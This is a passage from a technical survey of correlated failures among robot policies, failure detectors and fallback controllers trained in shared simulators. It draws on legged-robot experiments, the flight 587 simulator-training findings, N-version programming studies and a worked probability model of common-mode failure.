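where A is the size of the stroke and f its frequency. A stroke a quarter as large and four times as fast therefore gives the same thrust. Real fish get their thrust from swirling water behind a large, visible stroke. A policy with direct control of the motor settled on a small, fast flutter. Only 44 percent of the power in its tail movement was below 4 Hz, compared with 92 percent in the real swimming runs that the researchers had used to fit the fluid model.

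Randomizing the fluid coefficients by 20 percent either way doesn't solve this, because changing a coefficient scales the thrust of the flutter and the large stroke by the same factor. Their relative thrust in the simulator stays the same. Maloney and colleagues instead limited the frequency the policy could command. In a real pool, the limited policy came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 stationary targets. They never ran the flutter on the real fish, so their work shows that training moved into an untested part of the simulator, but not that the flutter would have failed.

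Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found a similar problem in a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Policies exploited regions where the network's errors favoured them, and the network almost never predicted a fall. The training recording its developers released contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. Singh also made 18 adjusted copies of the network. All of them predicted the test physics better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Singh ran these tests in another simulator, not on a real robot. A safe set derived from a network like this would probably include many states from which the real robot falls.

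The safe set can also become too optimistic because V takes a maximum over control sequences, so a state looks safe if even one sequence wrongly appears to save the car. The minimum over disturbances counteracts this, but only for disturbances in the model, which for Sahin and colleagues are errors in turning and sideways motion. The recovery policy then learns the controls that appeared to work. A driving policy trained in the same simulator may make the same mistake and enter corners too fast. Maloney and Singh both studied ordinary task policies, so their results are only indirect evidence about recovery policies. But training a recovery policy by trial and error also rewards it for exploiting the simulator.

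### Running the simulator as a safety filter

A robot can run the simulator during operation to check each plan before acting, instead of learning a safe set in advance. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for robot arms that handle objects of unknown weight and friction. The filter simulates the whole plan once with best-guess values and finds the moments when the grip is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit. It then re-simulates only those moments with many other values, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole plan.

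For each critical moment, the filter computes a score:

S = ∫ p(θ) · g(θ) dθ

Here θ is the object's mass and friction, p(θ) is the probability of those values, and g runs from 0 for a wide safety margin to 1 for a grip about to slip or a motor at its limit. The plan may go ahead if S is below 0.75 at every critical moment. Otherwise the robot can test the object with a careful movement to narrow down θ, or switch to a safe policy.

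Johansson and colleagues tried this on a simulated task in which one arm hands a box to another. They checked a 48-by-48 grid of mass and friction combinations at two critical moments. The scores were 0.733 for slipping and 0.781 for motor load, so the filter rejected the plan. They then imitated the effect of a test movement by giving the filter new best guesses and much narrower ranges. The scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the plan passed. Because the score S is an average, a plan can pass even if some plausible combinations would make the box slip.

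This filter would detect a heavy or slippery box if the box's weight or friction were within the filter's range. But it assumes perfect knowledge of the robot and a well-calibrated simulator, and its contact model uses a constant friction coefficient. A test movement could improve the friction estimate, but the simulated box would still be rigid, while real cardboard compresses. Johansson and colleagues argue that good simulators often already exist for robots in mines, space and nuclear plants, where operators train on them. Their experiment had no fallback, and they say a real system would need a separate safe policy. A fallback trained in the same simulator would have the same errors, though one that assumes less physics could avoid some of them.

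In *Sim2CBF*, Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) include the fallback in the live simulation. For each command the robot might give next, their filter simulates one step and then hands control to a backup policy. It repeats the simulated recovery with several random disturbances and records the worst result. The robot then uses a command that is close to the intended one and still lets the backup policy avoid failure. When necessary, the filter mixes in more of the backup policy's command. Knoedler and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot that had to avoid toppling a box.

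This has a practical advantage over a learned safe set. If engineers discover a missing effect, they can add it to the simulator, and the filter will use it immediately, without retraining. Until then, the same error affects the forecasts of both the robot's next step and its fallback. The method's safety guarantee requires a model and information about how far it differs from reality, so it has the same problem as the margins in *ConDR*.

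### American Airlines flight 587

Human pilots also learn recovery manoeuvres in simulators. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, crashed in New York after its vertical stabilizer, the upright part of the tail, broke off. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the pilots' training in its report *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004).

The aircraft had flown through another airliner's wake. It was banked 23 degrees to the left, and the wake alone would have rolled it only about 10 degrees further. The first officer turned the control wheel sharply and pressed the right rudder pedal, then pushed the pedals fully from side to side five more times. The resulting forces tore off the stabilizer within 6.5 seconds. The NTSB found that the wake had not put the aircraft in danger, and that the aircraft would have steadied itself if the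 first officer had stopped at any time before the stabilizer broke.

The first officer had practised recovery from large rolls in an American Airlines simulator. Instructors told pilots they were following a heavy jet. The simulator rolled the aircraft about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure it rolled this far, the software disabled the pilots' roll and rudder controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. The pilots didn't know this, and instructors told them to react quickly.

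The NTSB concluded that this exercise could have given the first officer the wrong idea of both the danger and the remedy. Pilots of large airliners who reported wake encounters usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and none reported more than 60. In the simulator, full control inputs had no effect at first and then helped the aircraft recover, so the exercise could also teach pilots to use them, a possible effect the NTSB called "negative training". In the real aircraft, full inputs had a large effect at once. In terms of a robot, the exercise may have distorted both when to start the fallback and which action to choose.

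The simulator's software also had an unintended error that made the rudder cables too stretchy, so pilots could push the pedals further than in the real aircraft. At 240 knots, pedal travel should have stopped at 7.9 degrees, but test pilots reached between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees. In 1997, Airbus's chief test pilot had written more generally that simulators were especially inaccurate when an aircraft flies partly sideways, and a manager at American Airlines had warned that the training could give pilots false confidence.

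The parallel with robots is limited, because American Airlines disabled the simulator's controls on purpose and the NTSB didn't treat the training as the only cause. Other pilots said the first officer had overreacted to wakes on earlier flights. The A300-600's rudder pedals were also unusually light and became more sensitive at high speed. The NTSB gave the first officer's unnecessary and excessive rudder inputs as the probable cause, and listed the rudder design and parts of the training programme as contributing factors. After the accident, American Airlines changed the exercise so that the instructor freezes the simulator once the aircraft is in an unusual position, discusses the situation with the pilot and then hands over the controls.

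## What robot experiments have measured

Much of the hardware evidence on linked failures comes from one system for a four-legged robot. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained its policy, fallback and alarm network in a single simulator, Isaac Gym. The alarm network predicts the policy's failures instead of detecting unfamiliar conditions. The robot did well in its developers' first tests, but it mostly failed in two later studies when it carried a payload or ran on a soapy or oily floor. Nobody designed these tests to study linked failures, so they leave some doubt about which part caused the robot to fail.

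### One network for the alarm and the recovery

The system, known as ABS, drives a Unitree Go1 at up to 3.1 metres per second. An agile policy runs towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. The fallback is a recovery policy that makes the robot match a commanded speed and turning rate as quickly as it can. The switch between them depends on the reach-avoid value V:

V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }

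Here s is the current state and s′ is the next state if the agile policy stays in control. ζ is 1 during a collision and −1 otherwise. l is negative within half a metre of the goal and positive farther away. V is negative only if the robot will reach the goal without hitting anything first.

Suppose l is −0.5 when the robot arrives, so V is also −0.5. One step earlier, l is 0.3 and V = max{−1, min{0.3, −0.5}} = −0.5, so the good forecast also applies at that step. If the robot instead hits something at that earlier step, ζ is 1 and V becomes 1. At the step before the collision, l is 0.4 and V = max{−1, min{0.4, 1}} = 0.4, a positive value that gives a warning before the collision happens.

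He and colleagues ran the finished agile policy through 200,000 simulated episodes and trained a network to estimate V from the results. They raised ζ gradually over the last ten steps before each collision. Without the gradual increase, the complete system collided in 14.7 percent of simulated runs instead of 5.7 percent.

The network's inputs are the body's velocity and rotation, the position of the goal, and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays. They don't include friction, payload or joint readings. The network therefore gives the same value on a dry floor and an oily one for the same motion among the same obstacles.

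The agile policy keeps control while the estimated V is below −0.05. Otherwise the recovery policy takes over and follows a command that sets forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. A search chooses this command using the same network that estimates V. Among the commands that keep the estimated V below −0.05, it picks the one that would bring the robot closest to the goal 0.05 seconds later.

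An error in this network can therefore delay the alarm and let an unsafe recovery command through. The search also scores each command as if the robot were already moving as commanded. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, slowing from 3 to 1 metre per second takes at least 2/(0.4 × 9.81), or about 0.5 seconds, and the robot travels about 1 metre in that time. With a coefficient of 0.1, it takes at least 2 seconds and about 4 metres.

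In training, friction varied between 0.4 and 1.1, and the body's mass varied by up to 1.5 kg either way. Another network, also trained on simulated data, turns depth camera images into the 11 ray distances. Both the agile policy and the value network depend on this network.

### ABS in its developers' tests

He and colleagues first tested ABS in simulation, with eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres. The agile policy alone collided in 21.7 percent of runs, and the full system in 5.7 percent. The share of runs that reached the goal rose only from 77.3 to 79.1 percent, because most of the prevented collisions became timeouts. This is still a gain, since a robot that gets stuck is usually better than one that hits somebody. But the test used the same simulator as the training, so it can't reveal errors that the three parts share.

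On the real robot, ABS completed 29 of 30 runs in a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground, while the agile policy alone completed 23. The protection channel therefore seems to work on hardware when the floor and the load are ordinary.

He and colleagues traced the one collision to the network that computes the ray distances, which missed an object in the dim corridor. The agile policy, the value network and the search for a recovery command all use those distances, so the object was missing from the input to all three. This is a small common-mode failure, though it came from one shared component rather than from similar errors in separate components.

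He and colleagues also showed the robot on icy snow and carrying a 12 kg load, which is about its own weight and eight times the largest mass added in training. These demonstrations suggest that a policy can cope far outside its training range, but He and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made.

### Retests with a payload, soap and oil

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, compared ABS with a successor called BAS. Three of the four researchers had also worked on ABS. In each run, the robot had to reach a goal and return without a collision. These are the successes in eight runs per condition:

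| Condition | ABS | BAS |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, no payload | 7 | 8 |
| Corridor, 5 kg payload | 1 | 7 |
| Wet grass slope | 3 | 5 |
| Soapy floor and dry carpet | 0 | 6 |

Chance alone would produce gaps as large as those for the payload and the soapy floor about one time in 100 or less, but it would produce a gap like the one on the slope more than half the time. BAS succeeded in 26 of 32 runs and ABS in 11. The paper's abstract reports a collision rate 2.36 times lower for BAS, but 2.36 is the ratio of the success rates. ABS failed 3.5 times as often as BAS.

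Carrying a load is probably easier than steering around boxes with it, which would explain why the result with 5 kg seems inconsistent with the earlier demonstration with 12 kg. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, ABS failed to turn 90 degrees with the 5 kg payload. It also took 2.37 seconds to run 2.4 metres without obstacles, compared with 1.52 seconds unloaded, so the payload clearly weakened the agile policy itself.

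On the soapy floor, by contrast, ABS ran the same distance in 1.40 seconds, slightly faster than on the normal floor, but failed every run with obstacles. The robot could evidently still run in a straight line, so it must have had trouble turning, stopping or switching to the fallback in time, but the success counts don't show which.

A test from another laboratory comes closer to separating them. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, ran a Go1 through a maze, with and without an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle. They tried ABS's agile policy alone, with its own protection channel, and with a channel of their design. Each entry gives successes in ten runs:

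| System | Normal floor | Oily floor |
|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 9 | 1 |
| With ABS's protection channel | 9 | 2 |
| With Lin and colleagues' protection channel | 10 | 8 |

ABS's protection channel reduced failures from seven to one in the developers' own hardware tests, but only from nine to eight on the oily floor, a difference that could easily be chance. One would expect the channel to help less on the oily floor, even though the policy needed it more there, if both the policy and the channel rely on the same assumption about grip.

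Lin and colleagues report that ABS intervened too late and drifted into the obstacle. The braking calculation predicts this late switch for a fallback trained with too much friction. Lin and colleagues' own channel uses the real robot's recent movement to estimate how far it departs from a simple model of a moving vehicle.

They also kept ABS's recovery policy to carry out the new channel's commands. A controller trained in Isaac Gym could therefore avoid most collisions on oil if it received suitable commands early enough. This suggests that the main weakness is the value network, which sets the timing and the commands.

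Another possible explanation is that the new channel simply made the robot more cautious. In the hardest simulated conditions, the new channel was active 59 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for ABS's channel. The robot's average speed fell from 2.03 to 1.22 metres per second, and a slower robot needs less grip. The hardware test shows that a different channel could have prevented most of the collisions, but not how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from lower speed.

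Lin and colleagues' simulated tests also raise doubts about ABS's channel in ordinary conditions. With normal friction and no payload, the agile policy by itself collided in 11 of 100 runs, compared with 12 when the channel was added. The obstacles had radii from 0.1 to 1 metre, while ABS's policy had trained with cylinders of 0.4 metres. The channel may therefore depend on familiar obstacles as well as familiar physics.

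### The case for one wider simulator

None of these failures clearly requires a second simulator. Isaac Gym can simulate a 5 kg payload and a slippery floor, but ABS's training ranges did not include either. BAS trained in the same simulator with payloads from −2 to 12 kg, friction from 0.25 to 1.5, and horizontal pushes of up to 15 newtons in each direction.

BAS also has an estimator, a network that estimates the payload, the friction and any shift in the centre of mass from the last 50 steps of body and joint readings. The agile policy and the value network both receive these estimates. With 8 kg on its back, the robot switches to its recovery policy earlier than it does unloaded, which addresses ABS's late alarms.

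In simulation across the wider ranges, BAS collided in 1.1 percent of runs, compared with 10.4 percent for its agile policy alone and 14.8 percent for ABS. Together with the hardware results, this is good evidence that one simulator can protect a robot against payloads and slippery floors if its builders anticipate them. The evidence doesn't show whether the wider ranges or the estimator contributed more to the improvement, because the hardware comparison changed both.

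A simulator may not need to contain the cause of a problem if it contains a disturbance with a similar effect. He and colleagues added random torques to the robot's joints during training to mimic the effects of errors in the simulated motors. When the policy was trained without these torques, the real robot hit its head on the ground while running. At the highest difficulty level, the random torques reached about 7 newton metres, almost a third of the policy's peak torque in simulation, which was 23.5 newton metres.

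In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea for a humanoid that protects itself when it falls. They identified six causes of falls on real robots and imitated them in simulation. For example, they simulated a slip by giving the foot a sudden sideways speed of 1 metre per second instead of lowering the friction. They trained both the fall detector and the protective policy on the resulting runs.

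On a real Unitree G1, the protective policy reduced the peak impulse of a fall by 22 percent compared with damping the joints. In simulation, it reduced a similar measure by 18 percent. The detector raised no false alarms in controlled push tests, though Meng and colleagues do not report how many falls it missed. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a safety filter that learned to withstand forces of up to 30 newtons from a simulated adversary. The filter then helped a real Unitree Go2 jump a 25 cm gap and land safely.

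These results are some evidence that physics missing from a simulator need not defeat everything trained in it. But a random disturbance can match the size of a missing effect without matching its pattern. For example, a hot motor that has lost a quarter of its strength delivers about 6 newton metres less than the 23.5 the policy commands. ABS's random torques cover that amount, but the hot motor's shortfall always opposes the commanded torque, and ABS's training episodes of seven to nine seconds were far too short for a motor to weaken gradually.

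The estimator in BAS also creates a new dependency, because bad estimates can cause errors in both the agile policy and the value network. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the estimates with random values from the same distribution, BAS collided in every simulated run. They take this as evidence that BAS adapts to its estimates instead of being cautious everywhere.

Random values are a much harsher test than most physical effects, which might shift an estimate only slightly. Zhong and colleagues warn that the estimates may differ from the true values because the simulator is imperfect, especially for friction. They rely mainly on whether an estimate moves in the right direction. If a hot motor resembles a payload, the resulting error could enter the system through this estimator, and none of their tests covers that case.

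### A detector from a digital twin

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, studied a robot arm whose policy learned each task from 45 demonstrations in which a person guided the real arm by hand. Only the detector and the fallback learned in simulation, using a digital twin that the researchers built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. The twin reproduces the scene's appearance and the geometry of the arm's movements, but not contact forces or friction.

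Ahmed and Begum ran the policy about 500 times per task in the twin. They moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees and added noise, and about 40 percent of the runs failed. For each step, they scored whether the object was in view, whether the image resembled the demonstrations and whether the gripper was well placed for a grasp. A small network combined these scores into one number, h, which is positive when the task still looks achievable. The detector then learned a value Q for each state s and action a:

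Q(s, a) = min{ h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) }

Here s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the policy's action there, and γ is 0.99. Because of the minimum, a single bad step later in the run makes Q low now.

If Q is negative, the fallback changes the proposed action slightly in the direction that raises Q fastest:

a ← a + 0.05 · ∇Q/|∇Q|

It repeats this until Q is no longer negative, usually after two or three changes, and halts if ten changes aren't enough. This links the alarm and the recovery even more closely than in ABS, where a separate policy moves the legs. Searching for actions with a high Q can also favour actions whose Q is overestimated, which is a form of the optimization bias that affects learned fallbacks.

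In 50 real-robot runs per condition, the policy alone succeeded 25 percent of the time at picking out a particular sweet and 20 percent of the time at putting an object in a bowl. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded every time at both tasks. The 25 percent can't be exact, since a quarter of 50 runs is 12.5, but a small correction would barely change the improvement.

A protection channel can evidently work well even if its simulator lacks contact physics, probably because most of the failures were geometric. The arm went to the wrong place, turned the gripper the wrong way or took the wrong sweet, and the twin can represent all of these errors. The real tests also moved objects by the same amounts as the training runs.

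The effects of the physics missing from the digital twin appeared when the gripper touched something. The twin had predicted success for 8 percent of the grasps that failed on the real robot, and Ahmed and Begum conclude that the detector may be slightly too optimistic near contact. They tested only rigid objects, and soft or slippery ones would be a harder test.

### Five copies with the same mistake

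Ahmed and Begum also tried a detector that needs no digital twin. They trained five copies of the policy on the same demonstrations, varying the random starting values and the order of examples. They took disagreement among the copies' proposed actions as a sign of trouble. On 480 runs of the sweet-picking task, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than guessing. When the policy failed in familiar conditions, the copies tended to propose the same wrong action.

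This directly measures the mistakes shared by networks trained on the same data. Disagreement between networks worked better in Seo and colleagues' Jenga experiments, which aimed to recognise situations with little training data. Ahmed and Begum's policy, by contrast, often failed in situations that its demonstrations covered. Retraining a network on the same data from a new random start does not provide an independent source, whether the data comes from people or a simulator.

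The alarm and the recovery need separate scores. Ahmed and Begum trained a detector to classify each step as safe or unsafe, without looking ahead. It reached an AUROC of 0.987, but the recovery based on it succeeded only 6.9 percent of the time. Its output was nearly constant across most unsafe actions, so the fallback had little indication of which way to move.

TAIL-Safe's recovery scored 100 percent on this measure, but Ahmed and Begum counted a recovery as successful if it reached a positive value on their Q function, whether or not the arm then completed the task. That favours a method designed to raise Q. The real runs are better evidence for the complete system, but they don't measure the alarm and the recovery separately.

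### Which part failed

No published experiment appears to have removed one physical effect from training and then scored the policy, the detector and the fallback separately on a robot exposed to that effect. The closest is Lin and colleagues' test on oil, which kept the same policy and changed the protection channel. Its results give the number of completed runs, but not how often the alarm came in time or how often the recovery policy failed after a timely alarm.

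Other hardware studies measure one part of the system well but leave out another. Munn and colleagues counted RAPT's correct and missed alarms on a real humanoid, but did not test whether the robot's response to an alarm prevented damage. Meng and colleagues measured the force of protected falls without reporting how many falls the detector missed. *I-FailSense* (2025) reports that a failure detector trained only on simulated robot-arm runs missed many more failures in real ones. The paper attributes this to clutter and unstable camera views, so the result provides little evidence about physics missing from the simulator.

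The ABS tests are also limited because they mainly concern out-of-range parameters, such as payload and low friction. Soap and oil could also involve physics missing from the simulator, as a film of water does when grip changes with speed. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report the friction of their slippery floors. Measuring the force needed to drag one of the robot's feet across the floor at several speeds would help show which kind of error the robot had met.

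## The probability that policy, detector and fallback fail together

Data on linked failures in robots is scarce, but software engineers have studied a similar question since the 1980s in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. Multiplying the failure rates of a robot's policy and protection channel in the same way is valid only if their failures are also independent.

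### Hard inputs link separate programs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this multiplication usually gives too low a figure, even if the teams never exchange a word. Imagine every program that programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on x, so a hard input has a high θ. Now choose two of the programs at random. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(x)². In use the inputs vary, so the overall probability is an average over them:

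P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies. Multiplying the average failure rates gives (E[θ])². Because a variance is never negative, the true probability is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally hard. For example, if 40 percent of programs fail on half of the inputs and 60 percent fail on the other half, the average is 50 percent and multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26.

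Multiplying failure probabilities gives a much larger error when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99 percent of use, and every program handles it correctly. On each of the other four, between 10 and 70 percent of programs fail. A randomly chosen program then fails with probability 0.0058. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.0000336 that two programs fail together, but the true probability is 0.0037, 110 times higher. Once one program has failed, the other fails with probability 0.0037/0.0058, or about 64 percent, because the input must be one of the four that cause failures.

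A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with an invented population of programs that fail twice in 10,000 runs on average. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate would take 17 programs.

Voting even raises the failure rate on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs fails on it about 65 percent of the time. Ahmed and Begum had a similar problem with their five copies of one policy, which tended to propose the same wrong action.

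### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same inputs are hard for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

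The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

Suppose a robot spends half its runs on dry floors and half on wet ones, and controller A fails in 20 percent of the wet runs and none of the dry ones. If controller B has the same failure rates and fails independently of A on wet floors, both fail in 0.5 × 0.2² = 2 percent of all runs. If B instead fails in 20 percent of the dry runs and none of the wet ones, they never fail together. Multiplying their average failure rates, 10 percent each, gives 1 percent in both cases.

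Two controllers can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in a real project. They expect some positive covariance to remain even between different methods, and conclude that engineers have to measure it. They also warn against choosing a method only because it is different. If the second method produces much less reliable programs, the pair can be worse than two programs from the better method.

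Different sensors don't guarantee different weaknesses. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart whose safety monitor used LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, partly to cover the camera's blind spot. In a small test room, the LiDAR either missed an obstacle in that blind spot or measured its distance poorly, so the monitor was weak in one of the places where the cart most needed it. The problem had not appeared in the fully virtual simulation.

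### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1985) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a 200-case acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million inputs.

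Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate per program was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 commentary from Shape of Code.

The result angered supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to propose the method, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written nearly five years later. The critics called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA project with six programs in six languages, where the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and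 found only one identical pair among them.

Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs, had caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA project had not published failure rates or tested for independence. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since analysed 20 programs written with a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

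The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether engineers may assume independence. Its distinction between faults and failures also matters for robots. A policy, a detector and a fallback do different jobs, so they can hardly contain the same fault. But they can still all fail on the same wet floor if the policy turns too fast, the detector raises the alarm too late and the fallback brakes when it should swerve.

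Extra versions still improved reliability on average in Knight and Leveson's data. A majority of three programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than a single program. However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

### How much extra versions help

Later experiments found reliability gains from well under twofold to several hundredfold. In the NASA experiment, according to Knight and Leveson's reply, a majority vote of three programs cut the failure rate from 0.006 for single programs to 0.0002, a factor of 30. That gain is uncertain because another account gives a failure rate more than ten times higher for the single programs.

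That account comes from *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), which repeated the NASA task with 34 student teams. Lyu was one of the earlier critics. The programs had to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which could fail. In 100,000 random tests, 30 of the 34 programs never failed, and pairs of programs failed together 57 times. Multiplying the individual failure rates predicts about 63 such failures, so overall the programs failed together about as often as independent ones would.

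Cai and colleagues estimate that a majority vote of three programs is 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than one program. This is too high because they count each pair's joint failures once, although each pair belongs to 32 of the possible groups of three. With that correction, their raw counts give a gain of about 460 times. They attribute the improved reliability partly to a better specification. The NASA teams worked from an early version that contained errors, while the later teams received a corrected one. Removing mistakes from a shared source seems to weaken the link between failures, which is encouraging for builders who keep correcting a shared simulator.

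Language models have made such experiments easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents that write and test code. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs had the same mistake. The specification asked for the smallest circle enclosing three points, but these programs drew the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest.

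Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and voting is good at removing the failures of a single bad program. It did not remove the shared mistake, and many groups of three failed on the same 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined what kind of variety helps. They used 12 language models, mostly small or older ones, to write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent, 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting gave only 24 percent of the possible gain. Changing the wording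 of the request made almost no difference.

Failures were also more strongly correlated on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. About 66 percent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72 percent did on unusual ones. If robots behave similarly, giving the policy, detector and fallback different random starts or slightly different training will help less than giving them different sources of knowledge, and testing in ordinary conditions will make them look more independent than they are.

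### The formula for a robot

A robot's three parts don't vote, so its formula is different. For a given condition x, such as a particular floor, load and motor temperature, let

- p be the probability that the policy fails,
- d be the probability that the detector misses this or raises the alarm too late, and
- f be the probability that the fallback fails after a timely alarm.

The protection channel fails if the detector fails, or if the detector works and the fallback fails. That has probability d + (1 − d)f, which equals d + f − df. The robot as a whole fails only if the policy and the channel both fail:

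P(system fails) = E[p(d + f − df)]

The formula again averages over conditions and assumes that, within each condition, chance failures of the three parts are unrelated. It also ignores false alarms, which could make a healthy robot fall if the fallback is dangerous.

Suppose a physical effect that the simulator lacks is present in 1 percent of runs. Without it, each part fails with probability 0.001, and with it, each fails with probability 0.5. These figures are invented, but they show how the formula behaves. Each part's average failure rate is

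0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

A builder who tests the parts separately, finds this rate for each and assumes independence will put 0.00599 into the formula three times. The result is 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 7 failures in 100,000 runs. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of run separately:

0.99 × 0.001 × 0.001999 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.00375

That is 375 failures in 100,000 runs, about 52 times the builder's figure. Nearly all happen in the 1 percent of runs with the missing physics.

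Suppose the builder replaces one or both parts of the channel with parts that fail at the same average rate, 0.00599, whether or not the missing physics is present:

| Parts independent of the missing physics | Failures in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 375 |
| Detector only | 252 |
| Fallback only | 252 |
| Detector and fallback | 7 |

Replacing only the detector removes a third of the failures. The new detector nearly always raises the alarm, but the fallback that then takes over still fails half the time, so even a perfect detector would leave about 250 failures. Replacing only the fallback has the same effect, because the old detector still misses half of the dangerous runs.

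An independent channel doesn't need to be very good to match the shared one. If it fails with probability c, the robot fails in 0.00599 × c of runs, which equals the shared channel's 0.00375 when c is about 63 percent. An ordinary test would make the shared channel look far better, because that channel fails in less than 1 percent of all runs. But it fails in 63 percent of the runs in which the policy has failed, which are the only runs in which the robot needs it.

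The harm comes from a link between the policy and the channel. A link between the detector and the fallback does little harm in itself, because fewer runs have a broken channel when the two fail in the same runs. Suppose the detector and fallback both come from a different source than the policy, and that source has its own missing physics in a different, unrelated 1 percent of runs. With the same failure rates as before, the system fails about 6 times in 100,000 runs, slightly less often than if the detector and fallback were also independent of each other.

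### How the result depends on the assumed figures

The factor of 52 depends on invented figures, so the next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the failure rate at which an independent channel would be only as good as the shared one.

| Changed assumption | Failures in 100,000 runs, by multiplying averages | True failures in 100,000 runs | Ratio | Break-even rate for an independent channel |
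|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 375 | 52 | 63% |
| Missing physics in 0.1% of runs | 0.45 | 38 | 84 | 25% |
| Missing physics in 10% of runs | 505 | 3,750 | 7 | 74% |
| Each part fails 10% of the time with missing physics | 0.79 | 19 | 24 | 10% |
| Each part fails 1% of the time without missing physics | 44 | 395 | 9 | 26% |

The ratio is a poor measure of danger because it is highest when the missing physics is very rare, which is when the robot fails much less often. The number of failures depends heavily on how often each part fails when the missing physics is present. If each part fails in 10 percent of those runs instead of 50, the number of failures drops from 375 to 19. So it would matter if a detector could notice hot motors from the lagging joints, even though its simulator had no model of heat.

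The formula's assumption about chance failures is also doubtful, because missing physics can be mild or severe. Suppose half of the affected runs are mild and half severe, and each part fails in 10 percent of the mild runs and 90 percent of the severe ones. Each part's average failure rate is still 50 percent, but the failures rise from 375 to 455 in 100,000 runs. Eckhardt and Lee's result therefore also applies within the affected runs.

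Severe effects may also be easier to detect. Suppose the detector misses 10 percent of the severe runs and 90 percent of the mild ones, while the other two parts behave as before. The total is still 455, because the fallback fails in most of the severe runs. If the fallback also works in most severe runs and fails in most mild ones, the total falls to 135. The same average rates could produce a total anywhere from almost zero to 500, depending on which runs each part fails in.

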